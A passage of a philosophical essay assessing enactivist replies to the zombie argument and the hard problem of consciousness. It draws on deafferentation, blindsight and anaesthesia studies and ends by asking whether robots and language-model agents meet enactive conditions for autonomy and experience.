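The argument depends on what "perceptual abilities" means in the fourth step. In a review of Thompson's *Mind in Life*, Siewert accepted Husserl's analysis of our own perception but doubted that it made zombies incoherent. We also have objective concepts of space and motion, and with these we can apparently conceive of beings that move around and respond to stimulation as we do, although nothing looks or feels any way to them. If perceiving a cup means that the cup appears to the perceiver, a zombie does not perceive cups, and Chalmers never needed to say that it does. If perceiving it means tracking it, walking around it and reaching for its handle, Thompson has to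 show that a body could not do these things without experience.

Thompson answered that consciousness has a function, because our ability to pick out and track objects depends on it. He denied that he had built experience into the concept of perception. He and Hanna had also objected that the zombie scenario treats experience as unnecessary to the lives we lead.

But experience could play a role in our perception without making zombies inconceivable. Chalmers gives the example of a dualist who thinks, like Descartes, that the mind moves the body. This dualist can still conceive of a physically identical being without a mind. Either there would be gaps in the causes of its movements or something else would fill them, and neither idea is contradictory.

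### Two kinds of duplicate

Siewert returned to the subject in *Embodied Consciousness and the Explanatory Gap*, written for the 2011 issue of the Journal of Consciousness Studies on Thompson's book. He distinguished a zombie world functionally equivalent to ours from one physically equivalent to it. A functional duplicate of Anna can do everything she can, whatever it is made of, while a physical duplicate has the same particles in the same arrangement.

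Thompson accepted the distinction and conceded that his argument applies to functional duplicates and does not show that a physical zombie world is inconceivable. This concession weakens his position more than he suggests. A physical copy of Anna would turn its head, process light and reach for the cup exactly as she does, so it would also be a functional copy by any measure available to a physiologist. If functional zombies were inconceivable in that sense, physical ones would be too. Thompson can rule out functional zombies and leave physical ones open only if perceiving an object involves something that no physiologist could measure. Chalmers could then agree that the physical copy does not perceive anything, and keep his argument.

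Siewert also thought Thompson had not shown that perceiving cannot be split into a felt part and a movement part, with only a contingent causal link between them. Siewert tried to supply this missing step by arguing that looking and touching are consciousness and movement at once. When Anna runs her fingers around the rim of her cup, on this view, her touching the rim is a single activity that is both bodily and felt, rather than a movement accompanied by a separate feeling. Thompson said he would have included this analysis in his book if he had thought of it.

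The view is attractive as an account of what looking and touching are, and it counts against the idea that experience is an inner show accompanying the body's movements. But it may imply only that a zombie could not look or touch. The zombie's eyes and fingers could still move as Anna's do, just as someone talking in their sleep can say the words of a promise without promising anything.

### Moving without feeling one's body

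If Thompson's claim about functions is partly about what human bodies can do without experience, empirical evidence should bear on it. Ian Waterman, whom researchers call IW, lost touch, pressure and proprioception (the sense of the body's position and movement) from the neck down after a viral infection at 19. According to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, he still feels pain and temperature, and his motor nerves work, but at first he could not control his movements. He taught himself to control them by watching his limbs and planning every action. He has to think even about sitting, and when a cold dulls his concentration, he cannot control his body well enough to stay up.

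Other patients have similar difficulties. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* describes GL, who lost these senses from the mouth down and never walked unaided again. *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* describes GO, a patient tested in 1982, who could tap his fingers or trace shapes with visual guidance, but not after about 30 seconds without it. In *The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery*, ter Horst, Cole and colleagues (2012) gave Waterman a mental rotation task and found that his ability to imagine movements was also impaired, while his visual imagery was enhanced.

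These cases fit Thompson's view that bodily feeling matters for action, but they do not show that the feeling itself guides action. The damaged nerves had carried signals and produced feelings, and the patients lost both. A zombie would lack the feelings but still have the signals. To separate the effects of the two, researchers would need someone who had lost the feelings but whose nerve signals still guided movement as before.

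The cases do not refute Thompson either. Waterman guides his hands by sight, so he can evidently locate objects without feeling where his arms and legs are. But he still has normal sensation from his neck muscles, and both he and GL sense the position of their heads in space. Husserl's analysis requires only some bodily experience, so a counterexample would be a person who perceived stable objects with no sense of her own movement.

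### Acting on what one cannot see

Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 left a woman known as D.F. unable to recognize objects by their shape, although she still sees colour and texture normally. David Milner and colleagues showed her an upright disc with a large slot that they set at different angles. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* recounts that her reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the actual angle. But she could put her hand or a card through the slot without difficulty, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position. In a later experiment, she could not match the slot's angle by turning a plaque with her arm held still, yet she put the same plaque through the slot accurately.

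Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, attribute the difference to two pathways in the brain. The ventral stream produces what a person consciously sees, and the dorsal stream guides actions such as grasping. The poisoning damaged the ventral stream most.

Hesse and Schenk (2013) report in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery* that D.F.'s spared reaching and grasping suffer when the target lies at the edge of her vision. Schenk also found that the contrast may not be between action and perception. According to *Sharing the World*, D.F. can tell which of two dots is nearer to her finger, but has trouble telling which is nearer to a cross. This could help Thompson's case, because D.F. does badly when she has to relate things to each other instead of to her own hand, and a stable object's shape does not depend on where the perceiver's hand is.

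In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond to things they say they cannot see. The abilities surveyed in *Unconscious knowledge* include telling an X from an O well above chance, grasping objects and walking around obstacles. One patient, TN, lost his visual cortex on both sides at 52, in two strokes 36 days apart. In one test, researchers flashed small white circles at 64 positions in front of him, and he reported none of them (*Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*). In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he had nonetheless walked along a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything. In daily life he still uses a stick and needs someone to guide him, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception*.

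Some blindsight may involve faint experience. Researchers distinguish type I, in which patients report no awareness, from type II, in which they are aware of something, such as fast movement. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) first reproduced the usual findings with a patient, GR. A third experiment suggested that she had severely degraded conscious vision and was not using unconscious vision at all.

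D.F. provides better evidence than most blindsight patients, because her reports of the slot's angle were close to useless, yet she posted a card through it accurately. These cases make it risky to infer that a task requires experience just because we usually have experience when we do it. But none of these people is a zombie, even temporarily. D.F. and TN were awake and could feel their bodies move, and Thompson's argument concerns bodily experience, not vision. They also perform worse than people with normal sight. A defender of Thompson could attribute this to the missing experience, but the brain damage explains it equally well.

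### Robots that track their own movement

Robots offer a different kind of test, because engineers know which signals control them. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues reported that their four-legged robot ANYmal had finished an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people. Its controller combined a map of the terrain with readings from its joints. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that their drone Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Swift tracked the gates as its own flight changed how they looked on camera, and it combined the images with readings from a motion sensor.

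Both machines use information about their own movement to interpret changing input, which is part of what Husserl thought kinaesthesis makes possible. If they have no experience, at least this part of perception does not require it. But nobody has shown that they have none, and someone who thinks the right sensorimotor loop is enough for bodily experience could say that ANYmal has a little. A critic who uses robots against Thompson therefore has to assume that a system can use such a loop without feeling anything, which is what the two sides disagree about.

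Thompson can hardly take this way out himself, because he denied that a guided missile masters its own sensory changes. If he says the same of the drone, he has to explain what the drone fails to do when it tracks a gate. He could point to Anna's other abilities, since neither robot comes close to being her functional duplicate, but then his argument would no longer rest on tracking objects in space.

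### How much of the argument survives

Thompson said that he had not derived a contradiction from the idea of a zombie and did not think he needed to. He thought that people who call zombies conceivable must describe one in enough detail to make it intelligible, and he knew of nobody who had. Chalmers himself proposes a similar standard for a demanding kind of conceivability, where one can fill in any detail of an imagined situation without a contradiction appearing. Chalmers thinks the standard is easy to meet, because imagining the absence of experience is no harder than imagining a world without angels. Thompson would reply that angels, unlike experience, play no part in how we see cups. That is a good reason for caution, but the first premise remains plausible until someone finds a contradiction.

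Chalmers could also make his argument without zombies. It works equally well with a physical copy of Anna that has a full sense of its own body but, for one moment, sees a slightly different shade than Anna does at one point in the background. Since this copy feels itself move, Thompson's argument about kinaesthesis doesn't apply to it, and neither does the objection that nobody can imagine a living body without feeling.

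Enactivists have a stronger case against the second premise. Someone who accepts Hanna and Thompson's necessary but non-logical link between an animal's mental and physical properties can admit that zombies are conceivable and still deny that they are possible. Chalmers calls such a link a "strong necessity" and doubts that there are any, because familiar examples like water and H2O work differently. Anyone who accepts one for living bodies needs to explain why it holds, as do many materialists when they identify experiences with brain states.

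The zombie argument therefore survives the enactive replies as a challenge to materialism and to the idea that describing a living body is enough to explain its experience. It gives no reason to suspect that any actual person is a zombie. Chalmers himself thinks laws of nature connect experience to physical processes, so that a physical copy of Anna in our world would taste its tea.

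## Whether the hard problem is dissolved or moved

Even if no enactivist can rule out zombies, the body–body problem may still change what philosophers have to explain, by dissolving the question, moving it or reducing it. A proposal dissolves a question if people who understand the proposal see that the question made no sense. For example, someone who understands gravity no longer asks what holds up the Earth. A proposal moves a question if the same question returns in new words, as when someone who hears that the Earth rests on an elephant asks what holds up the elephant. A proposal reduces a question if it answers part of it or makes part of it easier to investigate, which is different from reducing experience to the brain. A proposal can also reduce one part of a question and move the rest.

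Thompson doesn't claim to have dissolved the hard problem. In 2011 he wrote that the gap "does not go away" but takes on a different character. The old question, which he calls contrived, was whether anyone could derive a subjective concept of consciousness from an objective concept of the body. The new question is how a living being comes to be a subject. He wanted to reduce the conceptual distance between life and consciousness, so he was aiming for the third result.

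### The same question at each step

Thompson connects the cell to the subject through self-production, adaptivity, sense-making and the loop between sensing and moving. A biologist could establish that an organism has all of these without learning whether it feels anything. Thompson defines an organization as a set of relations among processes, so Chalmers's point that explaining structure and function doesn't explain experience seems to apply to organization too.

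Pre-reflective bodily self-awareness is different, because it is already a kind of experience. Siewert saw the difficulty in his review of Thompson. If an account of self-organization leaves experience out, one can apparently conceive of a zombie organized in the same way, but an account that includes experience assumes what it was meant to explain. Siewert thought Thompson would still have to show that self-organization constitutes experience rather than merely accompanying it by a law of nature.

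Thompson could reply that organisms, unlike bare structures, have norms. But if these norms are only facts about which conditions keep the organism alive, they are further relations between the organism and its surroundings. If they involve something more, that is what needs explaining. The enactive account therefore moves the question of why there is any experience at all rather than dissolving it.

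Enactivism is better at explaining why an animal finds particular things pleasant or painful than why it feels anything at all. If an animal has feelings, its needs help explain why burns hurt and why it enjoys food when hungry. William James pointed out in 1890 that this match between feelings and needs would be puzzling if feelings had no influence on behaviour. The match has exceptions, such as antifreeze, which tastes sweet but is poisonous. The norms set by the animal's needs also explain why finding antifreeze pleasant is a mistake.

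Albert Newen, who had criticized *Mind in Life*, developed a related idea with Carlos Montemayor in 2025. They proposed that the most basic kind of experience evolved as an alarm for threats to an animal's life, with pain as the main example. This reduces the problem by explaining what pain is for, and it gives a good reason for pain to be unpleasant and hard to ignore. But the hard problem remains, because a smoke detector also raises an alarm, and the proposal doesn't explain why the animal's alarm is felt.

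### What "life" means on each side

Thompson says the gap is no longer absolute because anyone who states it has to mention life on both sides. This helps only if "life" means the same thing on both. If the word is replaced with Thompson's own biological definition, the living body is one that produces itself and adapts to its surroundings, and the lived body is one that also feels. The gap then lies between feeling and the self-production and adaptation that the two share.

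Alternatively, "life" could be defined to include feeling. But then showing that a cell metabolizes would not be enough to show that it is alive in this sense, so the explanatory gap would lie between metabolism and life.

Aristotle observed that people call both a person and a diet healthy, and that the two uses are connected because the diet produces health in the person. "Life" seems to work similarly. Metabolism sustains the animal that feels, so it is no accident that "living" and "lived", or *Leben* and *Erleben*, are related words. But the fact that something metabolizes doesn't imply that it feels, just as calling a diet healthy doesn't imply that the diet itself is in good physical condition.

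Fuchs proposes a closer connection. Several brain regions receive signals about the body's heart rate, blood pressure, glucose, temperature and muscle tension, and the brain regulates the body in return through nerves and hormones. Fuchs thinks this loop produces a background feeling of being alive, with some degree of comfort or discomfort, on which all other experience depends. If so, the processes that keep Anna alive also give her this feeling. This reduces the problem because researchers would know where to look. But the body regulates a great deal without our feeling it, so Fuchs would have to explain why we feel only some of this regulation.

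### Alive under anaesthesia

Suppose Anna has an operation under propofol, a common anaesthetic. She stops answering within about a minute and will probably remember nothing of the operation. She is still alive by biological criteria throughout, since her cells go on replacing their components, her liver breaks down the drug and her immune system responds to the wound.

Patients under anaesthesia who do not move or remember anything may still have had some experience. In a 2023 study, Richard Lennertz, Robert Sanders and colleagues used a cuff to keep the muscle relaxant out of one forearm, and asked each patient to squeeze a hand soon after the breathing tube went in. Of 338 patients aged 18 to 40, 37 responded. Anaesthesia therefore doesn't guarantee that experience stops, though for many patients it probably does stop.

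Whether people report having had experiences while anesthetized depends partly on the drug. In 2015, Simone Sarasso, Marcello Massimini and colleagues gave three groups of six volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine until they stopped responding. On waking, the propofol and xenon groups reported no experience, while the ketamine group reported vivid dreams. The researchers had also stimulated the volunteers' brains with magnetic pulses while they were unresponsive. The electrical response was simple under propofol and xenon, but under ketamine it was about as complex as in awake people.

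Some complex processing continues under anaesthesia. In 2025, Kalman Katlowitz, Sameer Sheth and colleagues described recordings from single neurons in anaesthetized patients. The neurons, in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, distinguished unusual tones from common ones and got better at this over about ten minutes. Their activity also reflected the meaning and grammar of speech. If the patients were unconscious, even learning and some processing of meaning can occur without experience.

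Thompson could still be right that the lived body is a condition of the living body, since a condition can come and go. But Anna is alive, as biologists define life, whether or not she has experience, so being alive cannot be what determines whether she has it, and the common term does not close the explanatory gap.

Fuchs could point out that propofol also disturbs bodily regulation, since it weakens breathing and lowers blood pressure, and the anaesthetist has to compensate. But patients in intensive care can be awake while a ventilator breathes for them, so experience doesn't require the body to do all its own regulating. Fuchs might say that what matters is the exchange between the body and certain parts of the brain. Researchers could test this, but one could still ask why that exchange feels like anything.

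### Whether sense-making implies feeling

In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson (2022) asks whether all organisms are sentient, by which he means able to feel. He holds that part of what makes something a feeling is that it is pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. He calls the view that all organisms are sentient "biopsychism", a term he takes from the nineteenth-century biologist Ernst Haeckel. He calls the view that only animals are sentient "zoopsychism".

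Thompson sets out how an enactivist might argue for biopsychism:

1. A system makes sense of its surroundings if it sustains itself in conditions where it could fall apart, and regulates itself accordingly.
2. Every organism is such a system.
3. Sense-making implies motivation, which includes feeling attracted or repelled, and the pleasant or unpleasant feelings that go with it.
4. Sense-making therefore requires motivation and feeling.
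5. Every organism is therefore sentient.

He finds the third step unsupported. The concept of responding to what is good or bad for survival doesn't include feeling, and biologists can apparently explain how bacteria behave without assuming that they feel. He makes the same objection to the psychologist Arthur Reber and the biologist František Baluška, who argue that bacteria could not behave so flexibly without sentience. He adds that immune systems and insect colonies may be autonomous, but we don't think of them as sentient individuals. So even if all organisms are sentient, autonomy and sense-making cannot fully explain why.

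Reber and Baluška also point out that some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, respond to anaesthetics. Ken Yokawa and colleagues found in 2018 that anaesthetics stopped Venus flytraps from closing and pea tendrils from moving. These effects would be evidence of feeling if anaesthetics always worked by suppressing it. But the drugs affect cells in many ways, so critics reply that losing a response need not mean losing a feeling.

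Thompson then turns to zoopsychism and withdraws three reasons he gave in 2007 for thinking that sentience requires a nervous system. One was that a single cell is unlikely to have pre-reflective self-awareness. He now thinks this argument ignored the possibility that a bacterium senses its own movement, in which case one could ask whether it feels alive.

The most detailed case for zoopsychism that he discusses comes from Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka. They propose that "unlimited associative learning" is a sign of consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of stimuli, connect events separated in time, build chains of associations and revise what it has learned. Ginsburg and Jablonka find it in most vertebrates, some molluscs such as octopuses, and some arthropods such as honey bees.

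Thompson objects that this ability could at most show that an animal is conscious, since an animal without it might still feel. He also considers any such test circular. Researchers need a tested theory of consciousness to find out which organisms are sentient, but they can't test the theory without assuming something about which organisms are sentient.

How organisms look to us does not settle the matter either. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith looked at what bacteria do and thought that feeling was not involved. Thompson readily sees feeling there, and recalls that the biologist Lynn Margulis changed his view of life by showing him films of microbes.

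Thompson concludes that neither case is decisive and that a "conceptual and inferential gap" remains between responding to value and feeling it. This strongly supports the view that the problem has moved, since he finds the gap inside the enactive account itself. Even if every organism did feel, one could still ask why sense-making comes with feeling. Thompson suggests that biologists could assume that it does and see whether this leads to better research. Better research would be a reason to accept the connection, but it might not explain why the connection holds.

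### From matter to life

Two philosophers who commented on *Mind in Life* thought a gap might reappear at a lower level. John Protevi said Thompson's continuity of life and mind avoids the Cartesian problem but leaves him to explain how life and mind emerge from matter that has neither. He asked why Thompson did not trace mind further back and accept a form of panpsychism. Michael Wheeler worried that equating life with mind leads to something like panpsychism anyway, and that this hides the problem of where minds come from.

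Thompson replied that the gap between matter and life seems serious only if matter has no organized wholes of its own. Jonas had assumed it has none. He thought a wave was only the elementary events that make it up, so he called life an "ontological surprise". Merleau-Ponty held instead that even a soap bubble is a whole whose parts depend on one another, since a change in one place redistributes the forces throughout. On this view, life is a new kind of form in a world that already contains forms. A bubble still has no mind, because it does not regulate its exchanges with its surroundings according to norms.

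This is a good answer for life. If chemists can show how molecules come to form a self-producing cell, they have fully explained how the cell came to be alive in the biological sense. But the answer does not extend to feeling. A bubble's form doesn't make it feel, and if a cell's form doesn't either, Thompson still has to explain how feeling begins. The answer therefore resolves most of Protevi's question about life, but leaves his question about mind open for animals.

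Panpsychism would not settle the matter, because panpsychists would have to explain how the feelings of particles combine into Anna's. In his 2022 paper, Thompson suggests that they could use the enactive account of individuals to say where one subject ends and another begins. Biopsychists have a similar problem, because Anna consists of living cells. Reber and Baluška think that each cell keeps its own sentience while contributing to hers. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's remark that we hear the roar of the sea without noticing the sound of each wave. But the comparison assumes a listener, and biopsychists need to explain how a multitude of sentient cells could make up one subject.

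### An identity with nothing to bridge

Kirchhoff and Hutto argue in *Never Mind the Gap* that the only way to deal with the hard problem is to deny that experience and the physical are two different things. They think experience *is* something an organism does in engaging with its surroundings. If so, there is no gap to close, and neurophenomenologists can proceed with relating descriptions of experience to measurements.

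Myin and Zahnoun (2018), in *Reincarnating the Identity Theory*, argue more fully for this kind of identity. We usually explain how one thing gives rise to another by describing how the first causes or generates the second. But nothing generates itself. Clark Kent does not produce Superman, because he is Superman. We can explain why people should believe that he is Superman and why they missed it, but not why the identity holds.

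Myin and Zahnoun compare the search for evidence to a murder case, where detectives look for a suspect who fits the known facts. Experience belongs to a point of view and matters to its subject, as do an organism's activities. The details of an experience also fit those of the activity. A sponge feels soft as someone squeezes it, and the feeling fades when she stops. If she squeezes too hard, she feels her other hand instead.

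Some enactivists think there seems to be an explanatory gap because a person can live through an experience or describe it from outside, but cannot take both perspectives at once, just as she cannot see a Necker cube in both orientations at the same moment. They think people mistake this impossibility for something that science has left out.

Myin and Zahnoun are right that if two things are identical, no mechanism turns one into the other. If experience is an activity of the organism, it makes no sense to ask how the activity *produces* experience. But Levine had accepted that pain might be identical to a physical process, and still found the identity unintelligible. An astronomer who knows the orbit of Venus can work out why it appears in the morning and in the evening, but nobody can work out that a sponge feels soft to someone from a physical description of her squeezing it.

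Kirchhoff and Hutto's *Never Mind the Gap* drew criticism. *Crossing the Explanatory Gap by Legwork, not by Fiat* (2016) agreed that consciousness and embodied action are the same, but argued that one could explain this identity instead of simply positing it. *Identity or Dynamic Structure?* found it unclear what Kirchhoff and Hutto meant by identity.

Myin and Zahnoun also need to say which activities are experiences. The patient D.F. could post a card through a slot but could not report the slot's angle. She was interacting skilfully with her surroundings, yet apparently did not see the angle. A bacterium acts from a point of view in the enactivist's sense, and its surroundings matter to its survival. Either bacteria have experience, or the features that Myin and Zahnoun use to support the identity between experience and activity are not enough to pick out experience.

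Myin and Zahnoun concede that one can still ask why reality is such that certain activities are identical to experience, but they call this an existential question, not a scientific one. It is still very close to what Chalmers was asking. Strict identity dissolves the question of how the body generates experience, but the question of why these activities are experiences is only moved outside science.

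Noë (2021), in *The enactive approach*, charges more harshly that Hutto and Myin sidestep the problem and opt for reductionism and eliminativism. The second part is unfair to the identity claim as Myin and Zahnoun state it, because saying that two things are identical does not imply that either is unreal, just as saying that Clark Kent is Superman does not imply that there is no Superman.

### A change of stance

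Bitbol and Elena Antonova replied to Kirchhoff and Hutto in *On the Too Often Overlooked Radicality of Neurophenomenology* (2016) that Varela had been more radical than his critics. They thought he wanted to remove even the sense that there is a problem, and that this requires "a change in our own being" rather than a better theory.

Bitbol (2021), in *The Tangled Dialectic of Body and Consciousness*, describes a change in how a researcher regards experience. She usually treats it as one more thing to explain. If she attends closely to her own experience, she may come to see it as the background against which anything counts as an explanation, and then no longer feel that it must be explained. Bitbol admits that this is difficult for researchers and that critics may regard it as a dodge.

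Bitbol supports this view with the image of a Klein bottle, a closed surface whose inside is continuous with its outside. Someone looking at the bottle from a distance might compare the inner surface to consciousness and the outer surface to the body. Bitbol prefers the standpoint of an ant that crawls over the surface and works out its shape from what it feels. The ant has no view from outside, and there may be no shape beyond what it can reconstruct. Similarly, he thinks, we form our idea of the body from within experience and never compare body and experience from a neutral position.

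The picture explains why Bitbol distrusts theories that place mind and body side by side. But even if researchers must start from experience, there could still be an explanation of why experience exists. A change of attitude can also end someone's interest in a question without showing that the question was senseless. For example, a person might stop worrying about death after years of meditation and still not know whether anything follows it.

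Anaesthesia gives a further reason for doubt. When Anna loses consciousness, the anaesthetist's experience continues, and he wants to know whether hers has stopped. Bitbol can accept that, for scientific purposes, her experience depends on her brain. But whatever attitude the anaesthetist takes to his own experience, one can still ask why hers depends on some brain processes and not others. Bitbol's approach may dissolve the problem for someone who undergoes the change, but it gives others little reason to think the question no longer makes sense.

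### Explaining the appearance of a gap

Illusionists think the mistake lies in what people believe about experience. The philosopher Keith Frankish, who gave the position its current name in 2016, holds that experiences only seem to have the private, felt qualities that make them hard to explain. He compares the options to those of scientists faced with apparent psychokinesis, the power to move things by thought. The scientists could revise physics, try to explain the power with existing physics, or explain why someone seemed to have it. Illusionists take the third course with felt qualities, so they have to explain why people judge that these qualities exist and why people find zombies conceivable. Chalmers calls the task of explaining such judgements the meta-problem of consciousness, and thinks it is largely one of the easy problems.

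A common objection is that an illusion of pain would itself hurt. If it seems to Anna that she is in pain, then she is in pain, so her pain cannot be an illusion. Frankish answers that it seems this way to Anna because her brain represents her as having a state with a certain quality, which leads her to believe and say that she has it. On his view, this seeming is not a further felt experience. The answer is consistent, but many people will find it incredible because it denies the felt experience they are most sure they have.

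If illusionism is true, it dissolves the hard problem more completely than the other proposals, since nothing has the qualities that seemed to need explaining. It also dissolves the body–body problem as Thompson states it, because there would be no lived body in his sense, only a living body that represents itself as having one. Illusionists still have to explain why the illusion is so strong, but that is a question about how brains work.

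Enactivists can't easily adopt illusionism. Thompson and Varela regard experience as the starting point of inquiry, so they would reject its conclusion. Hutto and Myin have a different difficulty, because they deny that basic forms of mind represent anything, and an illusion is a kind of misrepresentation. They could say that people acquire the illusion with language, when they learn to describe and theorize about their experience. But Hutto and Myin think that creatures without language have experience too, and on this account their experience would not be an illusion.

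## Whether a subject of experience must maintain itself

Enactivists cannot yet explain why making sense of the world should feel like anything. They can still hold that nothing has experience *unless* it makes sense of its world as organisms do, and this would count against experience in present computers. The argument has three premises:

1. Experience requires a subject with a perspective.
2. A perspective requires autonomy.
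3. Present computers are not autonomous.

If all three are true, present computers have no experience.

The argument uses "autonomous" in the enactive sense. A drone that flies without a pilot is autonomous in the engineering sense but not in this one, because its rotors, camera and chips do not keep one another in existence.

Thompson's point that experience comes with a sense of mineness supports premise 1. It is also hard to see what an experience would be if nobody had it. Even the meditators who lost the sense of perceiving from a particular place had the experience they described.

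In support of premise 2, Thompson argued in 2005 that a self-producing organization gives a system a point of view, because it determines both what the system is and what its surroundings mean for it. On this view, nothing is good or bad for a computer, even though its wrong answers are bad for the people who use it.

### Having something at stake

Unlike a stone, which can exist for a million years without doing anything, an organism must keep replacing its own material or die. Jonas thought all concern begins with this need. In a 1968 article that Thompson quotes, he wrote, "The minimum concern is to be, i.e., to carry on being." On this view, only a being that has to keep renewing itself has anything at stake, because its existence depends on what it does.

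Jonas also thought that organisms and artefacts stay the same over time in different ways. If carpenters gradually replace every plank of a ship, it remains the same ship because people remember it and go on treating it as the same ship. An organism also replaces its material, but it does so itself, and Jonas wrote that its identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) defend this contrast with a regress argument in *Defining Agency*. If a system were a single thing only because an observer treated it as one, that observer would need another observer, and so on. Some systems must therefore mark themselves off from their surroundings. But the regress shows only that some things are units independently of observers, not that they must produce themselves. A stone, for example, holds together whether or not anyone is looking.

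Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, adds the idea of precariousness. A process is precarious if it would run down without the system it belongs to. The reactions in a cell are precarious, so there is something the cell ought to do to continue, whether or not it does it. Di Paolo and his co-authors think that norms arise in this way. A cell can fail to meet such a norm, for example by not repairing its membrane, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the laws of nature.

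Constant self-renewal is not enough to give something a concern for its own survival. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, and it goes out when the melting stops, but few people would say it has such a concern. Enactivists can answer that a flame lacks adaptivity, because it does not regulate itself when the wax runs low. This is a good answer, but it defines having something at stake in terms of self-renewal and self-regulation, and both can happen without being felt.

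### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and his co-authors wanted a stricter definition of an agent than those common in robotics. A standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counts anything as an agent if one can view it as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. This would include a thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions instead:

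- Individuality: the system sustains itself and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of the interaction.
- Normativity: the system regulates the interaction by norms that arise from its own activity.

They apply the conditions to particular interactions, so an organism can be an agent in one interaction and not in another:

| System and interaction | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
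|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this helps the cell |
| A person with tremors from Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No |
| A kitten while its mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry is the hardest of these to define. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, and gravity does most of the work in both cases. Barandiaran and colleagues look for the difference in how the fall began. They describe the state of the system, S, and the state of its surroundings, E, with two equations:

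dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Each changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions Q. So far, the system and its surroundings are on equal terms. A further equation breaks the symmetry:

Δp = H(S)

Here p stands for some of the conditions in Q, and the equation holds only for a limited time. The diver changes p by jumping, because she stops interacting with solid ground and starts to fall. An agent can repeatedly change the terms of its interactions in this way, while its surroundings typically do not. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers can often choose what to treat as a condition and what as a variable, so the equations do not yet provide a clear test.

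Being made of living matter is not enough to meet the three conditions. Dennett had argued that large molecules can be agents, citing motor proteins, which carry cargo along fibres inside a cell. Thompson replied that these proteins do not meet the conditions. A motor protein relies on the cell to produce it, and its deliveries serve the cell's needs rather than the protein's.

### A missile, a language model and a vacuum cleaner

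O'Regan and Noë's missile guidance system changes course as its view of a plane shifts. It arguably has some interactional asymmetry, since the missile's steering changes how it moves through the air. But it does not produce or repair itself, and engineers gave it the goal of hitting the plane. Hitting the plane also destroys the missile. That alone does not rule it out as a subject of experience, since a honey bee usually dies after stinging a person, but the bee, unlike the missile, had needs of its own.

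A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Engineers turn one into an agent by adding a memory, tools such as a web browser, and procedures for planning and checking its work. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to such systems. They find it hard to say what the individual would be, since it could be the text in progress, the operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. None of these sustains itself. The norms also come from outside the system, because engineers choose the error measure and the ratings that shape the model during training.

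Barandiaran and Almendros think agents built on language models partly meet the asymmetry condition. A bare model responds to a prompt and then stops. If it receives its own output as new input, it can change the situation it responds to next. They compare such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes he leaves himself.

They also say that a model does not detect its mistakes unless someone prompts it to check for them. This is out of date, because current agents routinely test and correct their own work. But the objection about norms does not depend on this point, since a system can correct its errors by a standard that someone else chose, as a thermostat does.

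A harder case would be a software agent that earned money and paid for its own servers. If it stopped working, someone would switch it off, so its activity would help to keep it running. An enactivist might reply that an active bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself, while a running program does not, because its instructions stay the same whether or not it earns anything. It would be weaker to reply that the program would survive intact on a disk whereas a cell that stops working falls apart, since freeze-dried bacteria can survive for years without metabolizing.

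Some internal states of an AI system may still work like feelings. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes states that distinguish better from worse situations and influence what the system does. It objects that failing a coding test does not threaten the system's existence, and that the system has no metabolism for such states to track. But it allows that a functionalist may consider these states relevant to consciousness because of what they do.

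*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that language models are active only while they process an input. This is weak evidence against experience, because an agent may work on a task for hours, and people also have periods without experience, such as dreamless sleep.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low is somewhat like a hungry animal, because its behaviour helps it to keep running. But charging restores only its energy and does not stop its motor from wearing out. Engineers also chose the battery level at which it returns. If the battery runs flat, the owner can charge it a month later and the robot will work as before, whereas food cannot revive an animal that has starved to death.

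*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that autopoiesis requires more than a body. A robot lacks the network of hormones, cells and organs that responds to any change in the conditions an organism needs to survive. For an enactivist, this cannot be the whole difference between a robot and an organism, because a bacterium has no hormones or organs and still makes sense of its surroundings. The complexity of an animal's body may matter for feeling, but the argument from autonomy does not explain why.

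### Machines that replace their own parts

In 2025, Philippe Martin Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues described robots made of motorized rods with magnetic ends. The robots grew by adding rods from their surroundings or from other robots, and could shed broken ones. The researchers called this "robot metabolism". It goes further than charging a battery, because the robot takes in new material. But people had built the rods, including their motors and batteries, whereas a cell makes its own enzymes from simpler molecules. The rods also stay intact if the robot does nothing, so the robot is much less precarious than a cell.

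Chemists have also built systems that resemble cells. Also in 2025, Bárbara Borges Fernandes, Giuseppe Battaglia and colleagues reported making tiny fatty sacs that move towards glucose or urea. The sacs contain enzymes that react with these chemicals, and pores in the membrane let molecules through. A sac moving towards glucose looks like a bacterium swimming towards sucrose, but the sac does not use the glucose to build or repair itself, so by Thompson's standard the glucose is not food for it.

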